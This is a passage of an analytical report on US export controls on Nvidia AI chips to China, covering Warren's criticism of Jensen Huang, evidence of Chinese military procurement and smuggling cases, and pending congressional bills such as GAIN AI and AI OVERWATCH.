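- Huang made "a big donation" to the White House ballroom.
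- He "wheedled his way" onto Air Force One for the trip to China.
- He obtained a meeting with Xi, alongside Trump, about Nvidia's business interests.

Warren said of the arrangement as a whole, "If it's not plain old-fashioned bribery, it sure smells like it" (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026).

Semafor's account contradicts Warren's claim that Huang sought a seat on Air Force One. According to its source, Trump asked Huang to come, and Huang had earlier raised reasons for staying away. The source was anonymous and may have wanted to make both men look good, but the account gives specific details about the telephone call and the flight to Alaska, while Warren gave no evidence for her claim. Her broader point about access largely holds, because if the account is right, Trump wanted Huang on the state visit enough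 to telephone him and ask why he was not coming.

Warren was also imprecise about numbers. She warned that "millions more American chips are sent to China" while Congress stood by. If she meant advanced AI chips sold under licence, this was wrong, because BIS had approved fewer than a million by 11 May and very few of those had shipped. The smuggling figures she gave would not make up the difference. She valued the chips and servers in the criminal cases at "billions of dollars", but a million chips at tens of thousands of dollars each would cost tens of billions.

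Her request to hear from Huang himself was easier to defend. She said Americans deserved to hear him answer "hard questions - from both sides" about his part in undermining national security. Senators of both parties questioned him in December.

### Warren's exchange with Feith

Warren directed her questions to Feith, the former Trump official. She began by citing a New York Times report that nearly every branch of the Chinese military had sought Nvidia's chips. She said Huang had claimed that there was no evidence of diversion and that China's military had no interest in his chips, yet he refused to come and repeat those claims under oath. She asked Feith how worried Americans should be.

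"I think, very worried," Feith replied. He mentioned the military, domestic repression and China's commercial ambitions. He also argued, as Warren had not, that if American companies sell advanced chips to China, Chinese companies can use them to offer cloud computing in other countries and compete there with American providers.

This directly answered one of the main arguments for selling. Nvidia had said that its critics would leave large markets to foreign suppliers, and Kessler had said that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Both were thinking mainly of the market for chips, while Feith was thinking of the market for the services that run on them, where Nvidia's Chinese customers compete with its American ones. A sale to Alibaba could therefore help Nvidia and hurt an American cloud company.

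How much a ban on selling American chips to Chinese cloud providers would protect American cloud companies depends on what the Chinese providers would use instead. If they could offer a similar service with Chinese chips, the ban would cost Nvidia revenue and give American cloud companies very little protection. If Chinese chips were much slower or too scarce, it would protect those companies far more. Feith did not say which he thought was true, and Warren did not ask. Huang, who argued that restrictions had not slowed China, would have been the obvious person to challenge Feith.

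Warren's use of Huang's claim about diversion was less fair, because the claim was more than a year old. Domino Theory reported that Huang had urged Super Micro to fix its compliance problems on a visit to Taiwan shortly before the hearing. He was no longer speaking as though his customers could be left to monitor themselves. But he had not publicly withdrawn the earlier claim, and testifying would have given him the chance to do so.

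Feith had worked for Trump but opposed one of Trump's main decisions on chip exports. Republicans could not easily dismiss his answer as a partisan attack, so it carried more political weight than the same answer from Myers West would have. Legis1 wrote that the witnesses largely shared the administration's deregulatory views and that Myers West was the only critical voice, which is misleading on chip exports.

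### The request for a markup

Warren then described three bills, each with sponsors from both parties. She said the AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China, the MATCH Act would keep China from getting the equipment to make its own, and the Chip Security Act would help the government track smuggled chips. She asked Feith whether Congress should pass all three. "Yes, and kudos on the bipartisanship," he said.

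Warren asked Scott to hold a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the end of June. Other members also called for one. Scott, who as chair decides when markups take place, neither agreed nor refused. He asked Warren whether she was giving up the rest of her time, and people in the room laughed when she said no.

Warren had the support of a former Trump official and several Republican sponsors, but she could not get Scott to give a date for the three bills. He could not have been expected to schedule them on the spot. Still, the exchange showed the limits of her position as clearly as Huang's absence did, since she could put a request on the public record but only Scott could act on it.

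His own interest in the hearing lay elsewhere. He spoke of giving workers "tools, training, and opportunity to benefit from AI", according to Legis1.

Warren spent her remaining time on AI companies' finances. She said they were on track to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030, and Myers West warned that a collapse could hurt pension funds and lead to layoffs and a credit freeze. Warren asked each witness whether the government should bail out AI companies. Myers West and Rinehart said no. Feith preferred to spend money left under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip factories, and Flynn said he had not seen a proposal. That day, Warren and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require a Treasury research office to collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI.

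If Huang had come, his testimony would have been one part of the session. Senators could have tested his public claims during five minutes of testimony and a round of questions, but they would have had little time to go through individual customers or licences.

### Huang's visit to Washington, 28 July

Huang returned to the Capitol seven weeks later to lobby on a different subject, "open-weight" AI models. Anyone can download the numerical values that determine how such a model works and run it on their own chips. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that performed comparably to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials in Washington were discussing whether to restrict such models.

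Huang opposed restrictions. On Friday 24 July he used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). The following Monday, when Kimi K3 became available to download, Nvidia and several other companies issued a second statement, arguing that blanket restrictions would weaken defences against cyberattacks and leave power with a few closed providers.

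The next day he met Lutnick and members of Congress. Wallstreetcn's *A Major Push! From Silicon Valley to Washington* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, names two of them, the Democratic senators Mark Warner of Virginia and Adam Schiff of California. Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said afterwards that he found Huang's arguments compelling and was not sure open-weight AI was "a genie that can be put back in the bottle". The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026) also said the visit was about open models and Chinese competition.

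An Nvidia spokesperson said Huang was there to discuss the company's efforts to support "U.S. AI leadership", including its work on open-source AI. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in open-source AI, because companies that run open models on their own machines need chips, and Nvidia is the main supplier.

The meeting with Lutnick drew more attention to exports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it took place "amid China scrutiny". Lutnick's department was finishing a framework for safety reviews of the most advanced AI models, but it also licensed Nvidia's sales to China. In December, seven Democratic senators had asked Lutnick for a list of such meetings. What he and Huang said about exports, if anything, is not public.

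### The dinner with Republican senators

That evening Huang was due to have a private dinner with Republican senators. Warren criticised the dinner in advance in a statement that gave its date only as "tonight". Targeted News Service dates the statement to Tuesday 28 July, so the dinner was planned for that day.

Warren did not name the dinner guests or the host, and no public guest list has appeared. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was due to meet Huang that week to discuss several areas of AI policy, according to Ground News' *NVIDIA CEO to meet with Sen. Cruz on AI*, but it is not known whether Cruz attended the dinner. It is also unclear how many of the guests, if any, sat on the Banking Committee.

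Warren again listed the Mar-a-Lago dinner and the trip to meet Xi, and added the new dinner. "But he can't find even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public?" she asked. She also asked why Nvidia wanted to sell advanced chips to China and whether Huang had been "lobbying senators to kill bipartisan bills" that would keep the chips from the Chinese military, according to the text published by the Senate Banking Committee.

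She asked about the lobbying but gave no evidence that Huang planned to discuss the newer bills that night. Her suspicion was reasonable, since he had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act in December. The meetings earlier in the day suggest that open-weight models were at least one topic at dinner, and the conversation could easily have moved from there to chips. Huang could have cited Kimi K3 as proof that export controls had not stopped China, and a senator who favoured the controls could have replied that China had obtained too many American chips and used them to build it.

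Huang also met two Democrats, Warner and Schiff, on the same day. Warren's complaint about private access still applied to those meetings, and it was stronger than in June because Huang was now in Washington and had time to see senators. Her staff had asked Nvidia seven weeks earlier for a date when he could speak in public, and he had still not given one.

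## Whether Nvidia's chips reach China's military

The day before she invited Huang, Warren said on television that Nvidia's products were "actually used for military purposes". That statement combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Chinese military bodies seek Nvidia's chips.
- They obtain them.
- The chips add materially to China's military power.
- Nvidia knew that buyers were diverting its chips, or should have known.

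Public documents leave little doubt that China's military has sought the chips, and there is good evidence that institutions with military ties have obtained some. It is far less clear how much the chips have helped the military. The case that Nvidia should have asked more questions is stronger than the case that it knew what was happening.

### What military units asked for

At the June hearing, Warren relied on The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), published on 1 June. The newspaper reported research by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, including public invitations to bid. More than 540 of the records name a specific chip model.

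The A100, which Washington barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, according to WireScreen's 2026 paper on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*. The A800, a version that complied with the 2022 rules, appears in 70. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 to China until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. The newer H100 appears in 58 records, and its compliant version, the H800, appears in 17.

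Some of these requests came before the controls or during the year when the A800 could be legally sold to China, so not all 540 were attempted violations. But the buyers included institutions already on the Entity List, such as the National University of Defense Technology, which was added in 2015.

Some of the units that asked for chips simulate nuclear explosions, carry out cyberattacks or plan war games. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and surveillance, bought more American AI technology than any other service branch. Purchase notices usually don't specify what the chips are for, but in January 2024 one of the military's cybersecurity units in Beijing asked for four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking tool.

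### What they obtained

Warren quoted the newspaper accurately when she told the hearing that the military had "sought" the chips. The records show that suppliers agreed to deliver them but do not document delivery. John Costello, the former White House cyber official who wrote WireScreen's report, nevertheless told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military.

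His conclusion was probably right, but he overstated the proof. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, had to relist bids that were never completed, so some suppliers evidently failed to deliver. But suppliers are unlikely to have kept bidding for six years if they could never get the chips.

A purchase in October 2026 is more direct evidence. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $130,000), according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters report. The university has been on the Entity List since 2001. It bought the chips from a little-known Chinese supplier for its management school, so they may not have been meant for weapons research.

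The university's rental contracts are more suggestive. In January its cybersecurity school paid for seven months' access to two servers, each with eight H200s, to train and adapt AI models. In April another of its institutes rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid dynamics. Such simulations are standard in aircraft design but also have civilian uses.

Licensed H200s did not ship to China in any number until months after the January server rentals, so those servers almost certainly contained diverted chips or stood in a data centre outside mainland China. The two chips bought in October could have come from smugglers or from a licensed buyer who resold them.

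C4ADS, a Washington research organisation that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. According to its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the buyers often hid the chips in large orders covering many products. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry.

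Rented chips are harder to trace than purchased ones. WireScreen found that the military's Joint Logistics Support Force had awarded a 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) contract for computing time from a commercial provider. The chips can stay in a civilian data centre while the military sends its work there, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

An earlier New York Times investigation found that more than a dozen state organisations, some with military ties, had bought banned chips, and that researchers had used them in work on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters, according to The Decoder. In November 2026 Paul Mozur, one of the newspaper's reporters, said that a military-linked institution whose researchers had studied an invasion of Taiwan had used Nvidia chips (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nvidia Chips Used at Chinese Lab Studying Taiwan Invasion, NYT Journalist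 Says*). He did not say that the chips ran the invasion scenarios.

### How much the chips help

In February 2026 Warren sent written questions to Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, Trump's nominee to lead US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. Rudd agreed that advanced AI chips were "integral to modern military applications", and gave drones, cyber defence, logistics and intelligence analysis as examples. He also agreed that China was "aggressively seeking" such chips to speed up its development of AI-enhanced weapons, according to the text the Senate Banking Committee published.

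Rudd mostly accepted statements Warren had written into her questions, and he was more careful when she asked about policy. When she asked whether China's access to the H200 was a vulnerability, he answered only that the US military had to "keep pace with industry". When she asked about chipmakers putting Chinese customers ahead of American ones, he said this could impair military procurement but he was not aware of it happening. At the June hearing, Warren said Huang's lobbying had "alarmed senior military leaders". Rudd's answers do not support that, because he mentioned neither Huang nor Nvidia.

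Nvidia's main reply is that the Chinese military requested far fewer chips than advanced AI systems typically use. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that such systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. He called the idea that the military relied on a small number of Nvidia chips "silly" and said that China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare".

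Rizzo was right about the numbers. In the largest contract WireScreen found, the National University of Defense Technology ordered a cluster of 474 servers for about $55 million. Even if each server held eight Nvidia chips, a common arrangement, the cluster would have fewer than 4,000.

But training a leading AI model takes about 100,000 chips, and most of the military work in these records needs far fewer. The password-cracking unit wanted four servers. Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts suggest that adapting an existing model to a new task can take a single server. A few thousand chips spread across the right institutes could be useful to all of them, even though that is too few to train a leading model.

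The military can also use models that a civilian company has trained. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that China's military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Moolenaar is a leading critic of chip sales, but he based his account of Nvidia's help on documents his committee obtained from the company.

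If he is right, counting the chips in military hands misses much of the problem. A licensed sale to a large Chinese internet company could help the military more than two smuggled chips in a university, even if the company keeps every chip in its own data centre. Neither Warren nor Nvidia has estimated how much slower Chinese military work would be without American chips, a figure that would settle whether the contribution is material.

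### How diversion works

Because a restricted buyer in China cannot directly order a server full of Nvidia's best chips, it needs an intermediary in a country where the sale is easier. The intermediary orders the server, pretends to be its user and sends it to the buyer.

The largest known case is the one against three men linked to Super Micro Computer: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The scheme had four main steps, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*:

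1. Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use.
2. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to the Southeast Asian company.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The defendants and the company's executives forged documents to show that the servers had stayed where they were supposed to be.

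The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse to satisfy inspectors. The manufacturer audited the warehouse in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

Warren and the press have cited two sums from this case. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of them reached China but have not said that all of them did. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of servers went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

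Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported, and still denied the charges in October. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro says it is not a defendant, and it has cut ties with all three men.

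Sun's plea is important because Sun has now admitted part of what had only been alleged. A jury will still have to decide whether Liaw is guilty.

Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people in August 2026, accusing them of helping to forge documents for illegal server exports to China. Two were Super Micro employees and one was reportedly a senior manager at Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

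Most of the other US cases are smaller and follow the same pattern. A Texas case differs legally because Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The government seized $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The Justice Department alleges that another man in the same investigation, Yuan, discussed what story to tell US officials after they detained a shipment.

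| US case | Route or method | Pleaded guilty | Charged, with no conviction known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, announced December 2025 | False information about the customer; a Hong Kong logistics company | Hsu and Hao Global | Yuan and Gong |
| Florida, November 2025 | Malaysia and Thailand | None known | Four people, including Hon Ning Ho and Brian Raymond |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | Taiwan and a company elsewhere in Southeast Asia | Sun | Liaw and Chang |
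| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Thailand | None known | All three |

CyberScoop described the Florida route, and the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* described the one through Thailand. Authorities in Asia are also investigating, and prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

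These cases show that smugglers can move large quantities of restricted chips into China, and the procurement records show that Chinese military institutions want them. It is reasonable to suppose that some of the smuggled chips reach those institutions, but none of the cases identifies the military as the final customer, and no public document traces a chip from an American factory to a Chinese base.

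### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company, would be a much larger case than any of these if the suspicions about it proved true. It began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. Between 2022 and 2025 it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, reportedly more than any other company in Southeast Asia, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China, according to C4ADS (2026).

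Megaspeed rents out computing power, which requires chips, so its large imports are not evidence of smuggling. The important question is whether those chips are still in its data centres. US officials have been investigating this since 2024, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). No court has found that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

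The Justice and Commerce Departments published a partial timeline in November 2026. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then a senior executive there.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, it said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all carried out inspections or reviews over six months, and that these "confirmed that there has been no evidence of any violations". China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company still stood by the statement almost a year later.

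An inspection is weaker evidence than Megaspeed suggests. It can show that servers were present on a certain day, but the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared replicas for such a visit. The investigation was also still open when Megaspeed announced the inspection's result. A full count of the chips, checked against Nvidia's sales records, would be much better evidence. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of the chips. A count by investigators would be more persuasive.

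Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the authorities had also investigated Alice Huang but released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

The argument in Washington is mostly about why Commerce waited. Scott said on 18 November that the department had been "warned as early as March of this year" that Megaspeed belonged on the Entity List. "Howard didn't do it, we want to know why," he said of Lutnick, as quoted in Stanciuc's *‘We want to know why’* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed Commerce, saying many other departments had pushed for the listing. Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China.

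Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed nine months before the warning that Scott described. A listing in March would not have changed Nvidia's own sales, but it would have bound everyone else, including server makers and resellers that had Nvidia chips to sell and did not have to follow Nvidia's private list.

BIS announced on 23 November that it had added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, some of them Megaspeed affiliates. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing's wording would stop sales of chips made outside the United States. BIS insisted that it would, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting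 firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

### What Nvidia knew

WireScreen did not claim that Nvidia knew about the military purchases in its records, and The Decoder noted no evidence that the banned chips on Chinese markets had come directly from Nvidia. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly deceived the server maker's compliance staff, and Nvidia was one step further from the buyer than Super Micro was.

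The timing of Huang's best-known statement is harder to defend. He denied that there was any evidence of diversion in May 2025, the same month Commerce was asking Nvidia for its Megaspeed records. It is unclear which came first or whether Huang knew of the request, and an investigation is not proof of diversion. But Nvidia had good reason by then to avoid such a sweeping denial, and it stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks.

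Nvidia's public statements did not become much more cautious. In November 2026 the company was still saying that it had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the diversion claims the year before. If so, it is odd that Megaspeed was on the no-sell list. Nvidia may have been sensibly careful about a customer under investigation, but that would not mean it had disproved the allegations.

The Taiwanese indictment could change this assessment. If the Nvidia manager helped forge export documents, at least one person inside the company knew. This would not show that Huang or the compliance department knew, although US courts sometimes treat an employee's knowledge as the company's.

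There is more evidence that Nvidia should have vetted its Chinese partners more carefully. The Wire China found that around a fifth of them had sought to supply the military or organisations on the Entity List. Nvidia did not answer the publication's questions about how it had vetted these partners, but a spokesperson said that anyone could join the partner network and that members did not necessarily receive products. Membership therefore does not prove a sale, but publicly advertised bids to supply Chinese military bodies are the sort of red flag that BIS expects exporters to notice.

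CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* that at least two Nvidia customers based in California have Chinese ownership. This does not prove that chips were diverted, but if journalists could trace the owners, a supplier with Nvidia's resources could have too.

### Huang's case for selling to China

Huang has argued that concern about the Chinese military is overblown because the military does not rely on Nvidia's chips. Rizzo argued that it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology, since the US military would not use Chinese technology. Chinese regulations encourage the military to buy domestic products, and some of its contracts have gone to companies that advertise using chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. Huawei expects to make cutting-edge chips within five years and should produce millions of less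 advanced ones in 2026.

This is a good argument that the Chinese military would not want to depend on Nvidia, but the military may still use Nvidia's chips while it can get them. WireScreen found that units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands so that the purchase would look domestic. The preference for Chinese technology evidently makes units disguise these purchases but does not stop them. WireScreen's records end in 2025, and Huang's claim may become more accurate as Huawei improves.

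Huang's May 2025 remarks on diversion relied on the weight of Nvidia's systems and on customers monitoring themselves. But smugglers can hire a freight company to move heavy systems, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Self-monitoring works only if the customer is honest, and executives at the customer in that case were allegedly part of the scheme. Two defendants in separate US cases have since pleaded guilty, so there is now evidence of diversion.

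His commercial argument is stronger. China is the world's largest semiconductor market, and Huang says that if Nvidia cannot sell there, Chinese rivals will take the market with products that can already do much of what Nvidia's do. That would give them the revenue to improve. If Nvidia can sell there, Chinese customers will keep relying on American technology, and this could last a long time because software written for one company's chips is expensive to move to another's.

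Feith answered at the June hearing that the chips also help Chinese cloud companies compete with American ones abroad. Beijing has restricted H200 imports, which suggests that it will not let Chinese companies become as reliant on Nvidia's chips as Huang hopes. They could use Nvidia's chips while domestic ones are scarce and then switch.

There is also evidence that controls have slowed the military, though not stopped it. Costello said they had added "a lot of friction", and that the military took about a year to adapt, using shell companies and settling for lower specifications. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) warned that Washington could trade a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability with Beijing by relaxing the controls.

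Two of Nvidia's arguments are also in tension. If China already has millions of chips to spare, American sales do little harm but also give Washington little influence. If Chinese developers would struggle without Nvidia, selling to them preserves that influence but also gives them something valuable that they could not easily get elsewhere. Nvidia could reply that the military needs fewer and less advanced chips than China's AI companies do. This would reconcile the two arguments if the military did not benefit from those companies' models, but Moolenaar says it has benefited from DeepSeek's.

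### Huang's position in December 2026

By the time Huang testified, he had dropped the claim that there was no evidence of diversion. He had earlier been confident that customers would monitor themselves, but he wrote in his statement to the committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that it was "too complex". He also acknowledged that China, like every other major power, wanted the most sophisticated chips, and he did not repeat the argument that its military would avoid them.

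He said Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. He said the company had also developed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

He wrote that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips there, but he no longer treated the matter as closed and promised to cooperate with investigators.

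This wording leaves open whether Nvidia was negligent. Huang could be truthful about what Nvidia believed even if its staff had missed obvious warnings, and export law also covers a seller who avoids finding out. He came close to conceding the point when he wrote that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

Huang's view of the policy had changed much less. He still argued that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first. He now presented smuggling as a problem for Nvidia and the government to solve together, not as a reason to stop selling.

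## The bills Congress could pass to restrict chip sales

Congress can change the law on chip exports without Huang's testimony. Since 2025 members of both parties have backed four bills that would restrict what Nvidia can sell to China or what equipment Chinese chipmakers can buy. Sponsors have tried to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress passes it every year. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from that bill in December 2025. A year later they had agreed to include the other three, the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, in the next one.

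### GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

Banks and Warren filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the defence bill in September 2025, two months before they introduced it as a separate bill. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), a company that wanted to sell an advanced AI chip to China would first have to:

1. publish the terms of the proposed sale, including the price and quantity;
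2. give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms;
3. give those buyers preference;
4. certify that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, that it did not foresee the sale causing one, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better terms.

BIS would have to refuse any application that lacked the certification. The ban on backlogs might have stopped more sales than the 15-day offer, because American customers were already waiting months for the latest chips.

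The amendment also contained a non-binding statement that Commerce should deny licences for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. The H200's is about 15,800. If the statement had stayed in the final bill, Congress would have formally opposed H200 sales within days of Trump's announcement, though the statement could not have stopped them.

In October 2025, the Senate passed its defence bill with the GAIN AI Act included as an amendment (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Senator Banks then tightened the act's wording despite Nvidia's opposition (Bloomberg Government, *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill*, 2025). The standalone version of the act was sponsored by three Republicans, Banks, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, and three Democrats, Warren, Schumer and Coons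 (U.S. Congress, *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025*, 2025).

The White House wanted GAIN kept out of the defence bill. Four people familiar with the matter told Axios in November 2025 that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had led the effort and that the White House office that deals with Congress had joined it. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on 3 December that lawmakers had left GAIN out. The Senate passed the final bill two weeks later by 77 votes to 20, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025).

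Huang met the Banking Committee's Republicans on the day of the Bloomberg Law report, but that meeting probably did not decide the measure's outcome. Axios had put its chances at "slim to none" two weeks earlier.

Nvidia's wider campaign may have mattered more. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The figure is Banks's own. Lawfare, a legal publication, attributes the outcome to lobbying by both Nvidia and the White House. Because both wanted the same thing, it is hard to tell how much Nvidia could have achieved alone. The Senate had passed GAIN in October despite Nvidia's opposition, which suggests that the White House's help was important.

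Banks later said that the January 2026 rule on the H200 had adopted GAIN's "core principles". The rule makes exporters certify that a sale will not delay American orders, but it does not require them to advertise the chips to American buyers first. BIS can also rewrite the rule without a vote in Congress.

### AI OVERWATCH Act: a ban on some chips, conditions on others

Warren told the June hearing that the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China. Banks had introduced the Senate version on 30 April with two other Republicans, Cotton and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, and three Democrats, Warren, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada. The U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data-centre chips into two groups:

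- **"Restricted" chips**, which include Nvidia's Blackwell line, have a total processing performance of 21,000 or more. BIS would have to deny every licence to sell them to China.
- **Other "covered" chips**, which include the H200, would need a licence and advance notice to Congress.

Warren's description is right for Blackwell but incomplete for the H200. The bill would cancel every existing licence for covered chips and require BIS to refuse new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a report on how to win the AI race and how chip exports would affect it. H200 sales could then resume.

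The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so a Commerce Secretary who favoured sales could finish it quickly, and one who opposed them could keep the ban in place by never finishing it.

The April text also counts as "restricted" any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a performance of 4,800 or more. If Nvidia designed another chip for China, as it did with the A800 and the H20, the chip would have to be much slower than the H200 to avoid the ban.

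Once licensing resumed, BIS would have to send each proposed licence to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees at least 30 days before approving it, or at least 60 days for licences sent between 10 July and 7 September. BIS would also have to certify, among other things, that the government had no information indicating that the buyer supported China's military. BIS would find that difficult to certify for Alibaba, Tencent and the other approved buyers on the Department of War's list.

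The bill would also loosen some controls. American companies that met security and ownership standards could send chips to their own data centres in many countries without a licence, provided they kept most of their computing power in the United States.

Mast sponsored the House version, which would ban Blackwell sales for two years. His Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Republicans Rich McCormick and Andy Barr voted against it.

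It would also let Congress block a licence for a less advanced chip by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days, as it can for arms sales, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The Senate's April text has no such procedure. The president can veto a joint resolution, which narrows the difference between the two texts. Trump vetoed three such resolutions on arms sales in 2019, and the Senate failed to override him.

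The bill angered some of Trump's supporters, including the activist Laura Loomer, who called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", according to Freifeld in *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. In reply to criticism from Sacks, Mast praised Trump's ban on Blackwell sales and said his advice to the president was not to sell China the H200 either. Nvidia did not comment. In February the White House and Sacks still sided with Huang on exports, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

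By July, Senator Jim Banks was presenting the bill as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy". The version he got into the Senate's defence bill would ban the most advanced chips for 18 months, as his office announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). If it became law in December 2026, the ban could expire in June 2028, about seven months before the end of Trump's term.

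BIS already presumes it will deny licences for Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would cost Nvidia little immediate revenue. The ban would matter if Trump later decided to allow those sales, because he would need Congress to agree.

The July version also appears less strict on the H200. Banks's summary does not mention cancelling existing licences. The bill would require Commerce to certify that a sale would not violate existing controls on end users. For Alibaba and Tencent, this is a weaker test than the April one, because BIS has already approved sales to both under those controls.

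### Chip Security Act: finding chips after export

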